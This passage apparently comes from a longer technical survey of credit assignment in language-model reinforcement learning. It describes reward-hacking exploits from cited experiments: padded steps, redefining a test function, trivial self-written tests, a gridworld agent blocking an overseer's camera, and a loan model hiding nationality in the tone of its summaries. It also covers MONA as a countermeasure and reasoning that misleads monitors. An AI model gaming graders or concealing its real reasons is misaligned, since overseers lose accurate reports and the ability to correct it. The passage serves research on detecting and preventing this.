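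The model's habits are more relevant to dispositions than its scores. The model with reduced turn scores trained on outcomes alone for its last 20 updates. On films it had never seen, it still viewed 54% more frames than the outcome-only model, wrote longer reasoning, and marked a correction to its own work in 36% of turns, compared with 19% for the outcome-only model. This is direct evidence that a temporary step reward can instill habits that persist after the reward is removed, but it isn't evidence about precise credit, because the turn scores added information and goals that the outcome reward lacked.

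*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that a web agent with separate rewards for each step may keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. It recommends rewarding efficiency only when the agent reaches its goal, though a strict version of that rule gives no signal at the start of training, when every attempt fails. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques learned to repeat the same one, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

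The guide's preferred alternative is to have the policy imitate a teacher model token by token, which leaves no learned score to exploit as long as the teacher is sound. Zhao and colleagues also tested this. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the original model that was given extra hints. The policy hardly changed when the hints were reference answers, but when they were suggestions for each turn, its overall score fell to 0.044 and its reasoning shrank from 644 to 59 characters per turn. The signal was finer than any step score, but the teacher's advice was unsuitable for imitation.

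### Wrong scores and precise credit

These failures provide little evidence about whether precise credit sharpens exploits when it is accurate, because the models exploited an added reward. Under an accurate answer checker, repeating a plan doesn't change the chance of success, so exact credit for it is zero. An empty reply fails, so exact credit discourages it. The failures do show the danger of fine-grained credit that is wrong about what leads to success.

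These studies also don't show that the division of credit caused the failures. If the goal of training is the highest total of step scores, then the sum is the correct credit, because another step worth 0.8 raises the total by 0.8. Replacing the sum with the minimum changes that goal, so *Stop Summation* mostly compares two different rewards. Several exploits also arose when every token received the same credit. Rahman and colleagues folded the share of correct steps into one number per response, and Tiwari and colleagues did the same with the last or lowest score. GRPO then gave that number to every token.

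Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested the effect of wrong scores more directly. Their models had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could check them all and identify exactly which facts about a request determined the decision. The researchers scored the models' stated reasons against those facts, then repeated the training with deliberately flawed versions of the score. In every run, all tokens within a response received the same credit.

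Training with the exact score raised the quality of explanations on new rules from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One flawed version of the score measured only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything, in one case eight facts where three mattered. Its score on the flawed version reached 0.940, while its true quality fell to 0.667. Another version, which rewarded the model for including relevant facts but also didn't penalize extras, had the same effect.

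In another version, the scoring program randomly misread which facts the model had cited. At the higher error rates, this lowered quality about as much, to between 0.64 and 0.68, but the model did not learn to pad its explanations. Flaws that left the ranking of explanations mostly intact did little harm. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the score that ignored irrelevant facts always produced lower quality than the exact score, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. These results are direct evidence that generous scoring errors can produce exploits and that scoring reasons accurately need not. They can't show what finer credit would have added, because credit was equally coarse throughout.

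Formal mathematics is one of the few domains with exact scores of this kind. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to judge each step of a proof and places the resulting credit on the step's first token. Lean rejects invalid steps, but a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion. Rewarding every valid step could therefore encourage padding, unless the reward also depended on finishing the proof.

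### Credit that developers can actually compute

A defender of the argument about exploits can reply that the safety of exact fine-grained credit is irrelevant, because such credit is never available for a large model and developers will use estimates instead. Many of these estimates rely on internal signals such as entropy and attention, as *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) notes, and these signals may have little to do with what caused success. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

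The reply is right about practice, but the errors it groups together are very different. With sampled continuations, every estimate comes from the verifier's scores and the errors are random, so the policy can't learn to produce them. The credits along a response also add up to the final reward minus the starting value, apart from sampling error, so a hundred extra steps can't increase the total. A frozen step grader makes the same mistake whenever it scores the same kind of text, and training can reinforce text that triggers the mistake because the sum of the grader's scores need not match the final result.

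Methods that keep a response's total credit fixed lie between these cases. Adding steps can't create reward under these methods, but training can still systematically favor the tokens that the importance measure rates highly. For step-padding exploits, whether the credits add up to the verified outcome therefore matters more than how finely a method divides them. This constraint offers no protection when the verifier is flawed.

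### More informative rewards with uniform credit

A reward can also be denser without making credit finer. For example, a coding reward can count each test a program passes instead of requiring it to pass them all, but GRPO can still assign the resulting score equally to every token.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared a per-test reward with an all-or-nothing reward, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The model wrote solutions to programming problems, but it could also exploit the setup by redefining the function that ran the tests. Hacking took over slightly later with the per-test reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both rewards eventually produced about the same amount of hacking.

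Lower credit for early hacks plausibly explains the small delay. The first hack appeared at about the same time under both rewards, but under the per-test reward the first 50 hacks got less credit on average and hacking took longer to spread. If a hack is the only one of 16 responses to a problem that passes every test, all-or-nothing reward gives it a credit of 3.87, as in the earlier calculation for a lone success. Under the per-test reward, if five of the honest attempts pass 20% of the tests, five pass 40% and five pass 60%, the average reward rises to 0.44 and the hack's credit falls to about 2.6. The per-test reward gives partial solutions some credit, but the hack still earns the maximum.

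This experiment provides direct evidence about denser reward in one environment, but none about finer credit. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have varied only the granularity of credit while training against an exploitable verifier.

Rahman and colleagues made the nearest comparison, using a single grader. One scheme gave every token the same credit, based on the overall verdict. The other, Selective Advantage, kept positive credit only for tokens in steps the grader marked correct and negative credit only for tokens in steps it marked incorrect. It set all other credit to zero. Selective Advantage averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for uniform credit. However, without a penalty for extra steps, the model's solutions kept getting longer.

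The filter also changes the average update, so finer division may not have been the cause. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and the grader marks an idle step correct. Uniform credit gives the step +1 in successes and −1 in failures, which average to zero. Selective Advantage keeps the +1 and deletes the −1, for an average of +0.5. Any harmless step that looks correct is therefore reinforced on average, which would encourage padding. The researchers give a different explanation, that the grader missed more errors as solutions grew longer. Both effects could have contributed, and neither would occur with exact credit.

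The coding environment that Wong and colleagues released would suit the missing experiment. Half of the runs could use uniform credit, and the other half could estimate step values by sampling continuations and scoring them with the same vulnerable tests. If precise credit makes exploits easier to learn, it should shorten the time between the first hack and when hacking becomes dominant, without making the first hack appear sooner.

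## Withholding later reward from earlier steps

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models under two credit rules on tasks with exploitable rewards and measured what the models learned to do. The rules differed in how far back they assigned credit for a reward, not in how precisely they assigned it. The method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", aims to prevent multi-step exploits, which earn undeserved reward only when a model combines two or more steps.

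### Two ways to credit a step

In this work, a step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so one step can be a whole response of several thousand tokens. Ordinary training credits a step with its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with its own reward and an overseer's approval, which is a person's or a model's judgment of how useful the step will be later. Before training subtracts any average, the credit for step $i$ is

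$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval. The overseer has to judge the step without seeing how the attempt turns out.

To apply MONA, the training program records a complete attempt, cuts it into one-step pieces, adds the overseer's approval to each piece's reward and runs its usual update on the pieces. Success in the second step can no longer make the first step more likely. This is the same as setting the discount factor between steps to zero, so it changes the training objective. Within a step, early tokens can still get credit for the results of later tokens. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, as long as the overseer recognizes the preparation as useful.

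### A model that writes its own tests

In one environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the problem, and a frozen copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness but wasn't told to check how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the code, and its reward for this step was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the code score. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement but makes the setup less natural.

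The exploit is to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passes them without solving the problem. Some made-up scores show how each rule credits the tests, with no discounting in ordinary training:

| Tests | Weighted test score | Code reward | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

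If the policy writes trivial tests 10% of the time, its average total reward is about 0.53. Uniform credit would give +0.35 to every token of an exploiting attempt, in both the tests and the code. Exact credit would give +0.35 to the trivial tests and nothing to the code, because the high reward is already expected once those tests exist. Precise credit therefore reinforces only the preparation for the exploit, as it did with the thought about grading in the worked example. MONA gives the trivial tests about −0.01 after subtracting the average for the first step.

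A stricter grader would not have fixed ordinary training in this example. Even with a test score of zero, trivial tests would lead to a total reward of 0.80, well above 0.49.

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 updates, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used a list that was already sorted, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later the model's code returned a constant. This model earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward, did better on the separate tests and kept improving throughout training. Both models tried trivial tests during training, so MONA did not succeed just because its model never found the exploit.

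In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah stress that the main comparisons used identical feedback and differed only in how reward flowed back to earlier steps. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that a credit rule can determine whether a model learns an exploit. It isn't evidence about how precise the credit needs to be, and it doesn't show whether the habit of writing trivial tests would carry over to other kinds of work.

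The reason MONA's model wrote good tests is less obvious, since trivial tests are also correct and are easier to write. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the researchers, said the grader probably favored broader tests to some extent, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Even if the grader were indifferent, Lindner would expect the model to keep its initial preference for reasonable tests, because nothing would push it away from them. The choice of tests would then be an idle habit under MONA, neither rewarded nor penalized, though sampling noise could still shift it.

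MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the second step, the model sometimes wrote a special case for each test instead of solving the problem. The penalty for long code discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can detect and fix such exploits more easily than plans spread over many steps, because a single step gives the model fewer ways to undermine its evaluation.

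### Blocking the camera

To study longer plans, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. An episode ends after 50 moves, or earlier if a camera watching the hole detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent receives a reward of 1 for every box it pushes in, minus 0.01 per move. It can exploit this by pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view, then pushing both boxes into the hole.

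The researchers trained a separate, honest policy to push in just one box, and used its value at each position as the approval. If this policy would need seven more moves after a push toward the hole and nine after a push toward the camera, the approval is 0.93 for the first push and 0.91 for the second. But for a policy that has learned the exploit and needs 19 more moves to deliver both boxes, the value after the push toward the camera is 1.81. All three values are exact. Whether the push toward the camera looks good or bad depends on which policy acts afterward, and ordinary training uses the policy that is learning the exploit.

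Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, read the final rates for PPO from data that the original researchers had released, and added shorter runs in which a learned model supplied the approval:

| Training | Training steps | Exploit | Intended behavior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, honest policy's values | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
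| MONA, learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows differ greatly, and the original researchers averaged ten runs for each. Heath did not retrain those policies, so the agreement is not an independent replication of the PPO result, but Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment that calculates the best moves directly, without a neural network.

MONA could work by steering the policy away from discovering the exploit or by removing the reward for it. To separate these explanations, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced the exploit with the intended behavior in about as many steps as it needed to teach that behavior from scratch. They ran this test only three times, with similar results. Changing the credit rule can remove an established exploit as well as prevent a new one, at least in this small environment.

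The researchers also tried rules between the two extremes, which count rewards up to a fixed number of moves ahead. With accurate approval, looking one move ahead was enough to produce the intended behavior. As the horizon grew, the exploit appeared first from starting positions where the agent could quickly set it up and collect the reward, and it eventually replaced the intended behavior. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera required more boxes.

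Adding random errors to the approval made short-sighted agents incompetent, but a somewhat longer horizon could compensate. Lindner recalls that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 moves still gave good behavior with noisy approval. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it exploited the reward less than with very noisy approval. These errors were random, whereas a human overseer's mistakes may all be biased in the same direction, which Lindner considers potentially more harmful.

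### When approval predicts the reward too well

The gridworld approval was safe because it came from a policy that would never push in a second box. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval instead equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that earns the highest possible reward. They take this to show that short-sighted training can produce a fully competent policy. But the reward in Camera Dropbox is flawed, and the policy that earns the most of it blocks the camera, so approval set this way would bring the exploit back.

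An experiment with loan applications showed a similar failure. Gemini first summarized an application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The model trained with MONA came close to that limit, while the ordinary model exceeded it by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. The ordinary model did the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, so the penalty did not cause this behavior. *Do models say what they learn?* uses a variant of this task to study whether models state their reasons, but doesn't test MONA.

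The researchers then replaced the overseer's approval of each summary with the reward obtained when a frozen model read the summary and made the decision. The policy could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced decisions again.

This is a reason for caution about precise credit, because VinePPO's sampled continuations work in a similar way. They come from the policy being trained instead of a frozen model, so VinePPO is even closer to ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues exclude step rewards derived from outcomes for this reason. They arrange possible forms of approval on a scale. At one end, the overseer asks whether the step would help with a plan the overseer could complete. At the other, the overseer plays out the whole attempt and reproduces the credit of ordinary training.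 Approval closer to the second kind should lead to higher measured reward but offer less protection. The protection against exploits that take several steps comes from leaving out consequences that exact credit would include.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people also predict outcomes when they judge a step. In Ngo's example, which Filan recounts, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because they correctly foresee that the book will sell but don't realize that it will be propaganda. Filan concludes that an overseer who sees no benefit in the first step of a bad plan won't reward it, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it, but one who foresees only the good result may approve. Lindner agrees that this could happen, for example if the approval came from a prediction market, where some traders might foresee a high reward without caring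 how the AI gets it. But Lindner expects it to be less common than the two safe cases.

### What the model no longer learns

MONA also withholds credit from honest preparation whose value the overseer does not recognize. The loan experiment did not reward the model for including useful facts in its summary. The summaries were good enough because the applications were short and the model could repeat nearly everything in them. Lindner expects that performance would drop if the applications were long and the summary's length were limited, unless the overseer also judged whether the summary contained the relevant facts.

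As an example of lost skill, Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Go program, beat Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, but later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

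The researchers respond to this drawback by arguing that people can often recognize a good plan they could not have devised. They prove that a perfectly optimized MONA policy earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval accurately gives the reward that expert could expect after each step. The loan results offer some practical support, since the model improved with help from a grader no stronger than itself, although it also received the correct loan decisions as feedback. The researchers accept that MONA will miss some brilliant strategies and consider this worthwhile for systems whose plans people cannot evaluate. For the models of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead.

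Developers can recover some skill by making each step longer. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. But looking further ahead doesn't always help. Suppose one path brings rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another brings −1, +10 and −100. An agent that considers only the first step, or all three, chooses the first path, while one that considers the first two chooses the second path and ends up with a total of −91.

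Heath's results with learned approval show that a perfect overseer may be hard to replace. The policy never exploited the reward, but it also failed most attempts, and a policy that can barely push a box has little chance of carrying out the exploit. Training was several hundred times shorter than in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The approval model also learned from examples labeled as intended behavior or exploits, so someone had to be able to recognize the exploit, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

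Farquhar and colleagues note that even with a good overseer, a model may reason about its own goals and take a step that commits its later steps to them, though training never rewarded it for doing so. Those goals could differ from the reward, and MONA changes only what training reinforces. Ordinary training doesn't always produce the behavior it rewards most. In the auction environment in the paper's appendix, two models could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices, and they tried several ways of coordinating, but under ordinary training they settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

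## Whether the written reasoning stays readable and in use

Researchers also used the loan-approval task from the MONA experiments to test whether a model needs the reasoning it writes. This matters because developers often read a model's reasoning to look for bad plans. That works only if a person can follow the text and the model relies on it, and training can weaken either property without affecting the other.

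### Loan decisions with and without reasoning

In the main experiment of *Do models say what they learn?*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO, which assigns uniform credit. The reward depended mainly on a hidden rule to approve every Canadian loan applicant and reject every American one. The model wrote out its reasoning before each recommendation. After training, it followed the rule on 99.5% of new applications, but its reasoning discussed income, age and loan size and never gave nationality as a reason. When one applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, the model called this a minor concern if the applicant was Canadian and a sign of financial strain if the same applicant was American.

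Caleb Biddulph predicted in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) that the trained model no longer needed this text. Andy Arditi, one of the loan researchers, tested the prediction by forcing the model to give its recommendation at once. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt, and 81.3% of the time under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial, and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. But about half of the applicants are Canadian, so random answers would already follow the rule about 50% of the time. If the model reliably gets some applications right without reasoning and answers the rest at random, the reliable share is only 47% to 63%.

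Another test suggests that the model was using its reasoning. The loan researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its written reasoning rather than the new nationality. The two results are compatible, because a model that can answer without its reasoning may still follow it when it is there. The model apparently chose the tone of its reasoning according to nationality, then decided according to the tone. The reasoning was therefore misleading about why the model made its decision, even though it was readable and in use.

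Exact credit would probably have reinforced the misleading phrases. Describing an American's shortfall as financial strain makes a rejection more likely, and the hidden rule rewards that rejection. No run tested this inference, because every run used uniform credit.

### How useless text could survive

Biddulph's explanation is that training reinforces whatever text accompanied a high reward, whether or not the text helped earn it. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, and the update makes both the approval and the reasoning before it more likely. The model can learn to apply the rule through its written reasoning or silently. According to Biddulph, these two ways compete during training, and the mix at the end becomes permanent.

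This explanation needs a qualification, because even uniform credit does not, on average, push the model toward or away from idle text. It also can't predict reward once the context is fixed, since the model samples each token at random from its own predictions. Idle text can therefore spread only through random drift, a bias in the training method, or side effects of updates to other tokens.

Biddulph's account works better for text that was useful at first. Suppose that early in training the model writes favorable reasoning half the time, and approves 80% of applicants after favorable reasoning and 20% after unfavorable reasoning. For a Canadian, favorable reasoning raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, so it gets a credit of +0.3, whether credit is exact or only correct on average. Later, the model learns to use nationality directly and approves 99% of Canadians whatever it has written. The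 credit for favorable reasoning is now zero, but nothing reverses the earlier updates, so exact credit would leave the same useless text behind.

Results from other hidden rules also suggest that the text affected reward. For each rule, the researchers measured how often the model's stated reasons used the relevant attribute. After training, the model tended to use the attribute more often if using it had correlated with right answers before training, and less often if using it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, one rule was to approve applicants who spent more than they earned. A model that mentions income will usually reject such an applicant, which is sensible but wrong under this rule. Mentioning income therefore has a negative advantage, and both kinds of credit discourage it. The researchers call these results preliminary, and most of the changes were small.

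### A price on length

A commenter on Biddulph's essay objected that a length penalty would remove most of the useless text, at least if the reward otherwise depended only on outcomes and the test resembled training. The commenter noted that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, was trained without such a penalty and reasons at excessive length. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably work, but said that the loan model might stop writing reasoning altogether, leaving a reader nothing to examine, and that other models might learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

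A length penalty lowers the reward for text that doesn't help the model succeed, so precise credit should speed up the removal of such text. Consider a model that adds a remark to half of its responses, succeeds half the time with or without it, and loses 0.1 of reward for the extra length. Exact credit is −0.05 for adding the remark and +0.05 for leaving it out, in every response. Uniform credit has the same average effect, but success or failure also raises or lowers the credit for each response by about 0.5. The average effect therefore reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 responses. Estimated credit would be noisier than exact credit, but a precise method should still remove the remark sooner, even if a human monitor would have found it informative.

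The available experiments with length penalties used uniform credit. For *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a colleague trained small models on mathematics and rewarded correct answers less the longer they were. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions with a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, the penalized models were more likely to give the hint as a reason. In the most heavily penalized model, shorter responses alone could explain at most about 41% of this increase.

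An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reported that length penalties make models less open about hints. It counted a response as open if it contained keywords such as "professor". Feron and the colleague largely reproduced its numbers with a similar count, but found that openness increased when they counted only responses that relied on the hint. If a model writes "the professor thinks the answer is B, but I should decide for myself" and then picks B, its response passes the keyword test but not the stricter one.

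The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained a single mistake. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 94% before training to 84% after it. In half of the wrong responses, the penalized model had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length under several methods of length control, so a strong penalty can remove useful reasoning too.

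### Two measures of useful reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, extended the forced-answer test to every point in the reasoning. Their measure of causal importance cuts the reasoning off after each token, forces the model to answer, and checks how likely it is to give the answer it eventually gave:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

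Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near zero usually means the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

Their other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can follow the reasoning to an answer without seeing the question. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. High sufficiency suggests the reasoning makes sense on its own, though it can still leave out steps.

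Causal importance has the same limitation as the forced loan decisions, because a model that could have answered early may still rely on its text. The score also depends on where the important step falls. If one step settles the answer a tenth of the way through, only the first tenth of the positions contribute to the average, so the score is low even though that step was essential.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out concrete calculations. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

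The researchers then trained separate models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. Outcome training therefore tended to leave empty reasoning on tasks that didn't need reasoning. Causal importance also falls when the model gets better at answering directly, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the text got worse.

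Both scores after training correlated with their starting levels, at 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits Biddulph's view that reasoning partly reflects a model's history. It also suggests that finer credit would have done little on tasks where the model's reasoning started out vague, because no credit scheme can reinforce useful steps that the model never writes.

The first remedy was to supply such steps before reinforcement learning. The researchers chose eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, without training it on the answers. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy was also higher.

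The other remedy was to add one of the two scores to the reward. Raising one score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers worried that a model could earn the sufficiency reward just by restating the question, but the gains remained when they deleted paraphrases of the question before scoring. A model could also raise the causal-importance reward by putting off its decision until the last line, which would make the text more necessary without making it a more honest account.

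Other studies have also found written reasoning that contributes little to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30% to 60% of the steps written by open-weight reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. In *Beyond Semantics*, models trained on reasoning from unrelated problems did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Training with GRPO then made solutions more accurate without making the reasoning more valid. These results are direct evidence about reasoning under outcome rewards, but none of the studies varied the precision of credit.

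### Strange words

Reasoning can also stop being readable. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported garbled passages in the reasoning of several models, including R1. The R1 result now looks like a technical fault. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the test with Jose's code on a different company's copy of R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5.

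The new copy also answered more questions correctly, with an error rate of 48%, compared with 78% for the original copy, on the questions with the least readable reasoning in the original test. A commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* had also struggled to reproduce the R1 finding. Jose accepted that the paper had not supported some of its claims. Jose also accepted that badly configured servers had contaminated the results, so any garbling they caused is not evidence about credit assignment.

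Server faults do not explain every case of unreadable reasoning. OpenAI's model o3 learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In response to the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph doubts that this is an efficient code, since repeating a word would serve little purpose in one. Biddulph compares it to language drift, with o3's style slowly changing because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. Jose suspects that models get some use out of unreadable reasoning, even if they could do better with readable text.

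Precise credit would differ under the two explanations. If the odd words do nothing, their exact credit is zero, so precise credit would prevent random drift toward them but would not remove them once they were common. If the model uses them, they have a positive advantage and both kinds of credit reinforce them. A phrase could also start by accident and become useful once the model has learned to respond to it. Sampling continuations could distinguish these cases, as in the test proposed for boxed answers.

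### A teacher that has seen the answer

Some recent methods replace the single score with a signal for every token. In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher:

1. The student writes a response after seeing only the question.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with a correct solution added to its prompt, reads the response and predicts each next token.
3. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's.

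If $c$ is the added solution, training reduces the total difference between the two sets of predictions:

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

In one ideal case, the teacher's preferences would match exact credit. Suppose the teacher's extra information were simply that the response will succeed, and it adjusted its predictions by the rules of probability. With a reward of 0 or 1, this would give

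$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{success})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{V(x, y_{<t})}$$

An ideal teacher would prefer a token exactly when the token raised the value. A real teacher instead predicts how a text containing the solution would continue, and a writer who already has the solution has little reason to write "Wait, is that right?"

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this change in style. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems and counted ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column divides their word counts by their response lengths:

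| Help given to the model | Average score | Tokens per response | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

More help made the responses shorter and more confident. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses it had written with the full solution in view, and its accuracy on a 2024 competition benchmark fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they 
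used 800 correct responses written without help instead, accuracy was 51.0%. The model had apparently learned from the first set to write confidently even when it did not have the answer.

Self-distillation on the student's own responses had a similar effect in mathematics, lowering accuracy on the same benchmark by about 40%. In chemistry, it shortened the responses and improved accuracy faster than GRPO did. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of problems. The chemistry data had only six main types of problem, which the test shared, while in mathematics the model was trained on thousands of different problems and tested on new ones. When they trained on at most 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter, but at 512 problems it fell behind GRPO.

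### What expressions of doubt are worth

In the most direct test of token-level credit in this work, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO but capped the credit of the ten doubt words at −0.5, even in correct responses. All other tokens kept their usual credit. The model wrote shorter responses and became less accurate, though its accuracy fell less than under self-distillation. This is evidence that credit for a few words can change how a model reasons. However, the credit was deliberately wrong, so the result doesn't show what accurate credit would do.

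Accurate credit would probably preserve useful expressions of doubt. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues cut off two models' failed attempts at various points and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" The models then recovered about 15% of the failures. Without the inserted doubt, they recovered fewer, and almost none when the cut came 90% of the way through.

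Most doubts are false alarms. In the same paper, only about a quarter of the corrections that reasoning models made without a visible error came in attempts that had gone wrong. But a false alarm may do little harm. If doubt raises the value from 0.05 to 0.20 after a mistake and leaves it unchanged when the work is right, its exact credit is +0.15 in the first case and zero in the second, so doubt would be worth reinforcing even if three in four doubts were unnecessary.

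Uniform credit can adjust the same habit, since the average update is the same. Kim and colleagues found that GRPO made doubt words more common in Qwen3-8B when the model's long-reasoning mode was off and less common when it was on. They suggest that, before training, the model expressed more doubt than necessary in long-reasoning mode.

Self-distillation can also increase expressions of doubt. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026), a version that matched only the teacher's token predictions increased Qwen3-4B's use of doubt words by 70.9%. Responses grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens during training as the model kept reconsidering its work, but average accuracy on four competition benchmarks ended at 42.4%, below the original model's 46.8%.

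Arib and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's attention, meaning how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of the text. Doubt words then rose by only 4.4%, and accuracy reached 50.8%. Arib and colleagues suggest that matching predictions alone encouraged the student to reconsider without teaching it which earlier steps to revisit. Their models, data and training settings differed from those of Kim and colleagues, so it isn't clear why the effect on doubt reversed. In both studies, a dense signal changed how often the model expressed doubt in its written reasoning and made it less accurate at mathematics.

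### Praise and blame move the same words

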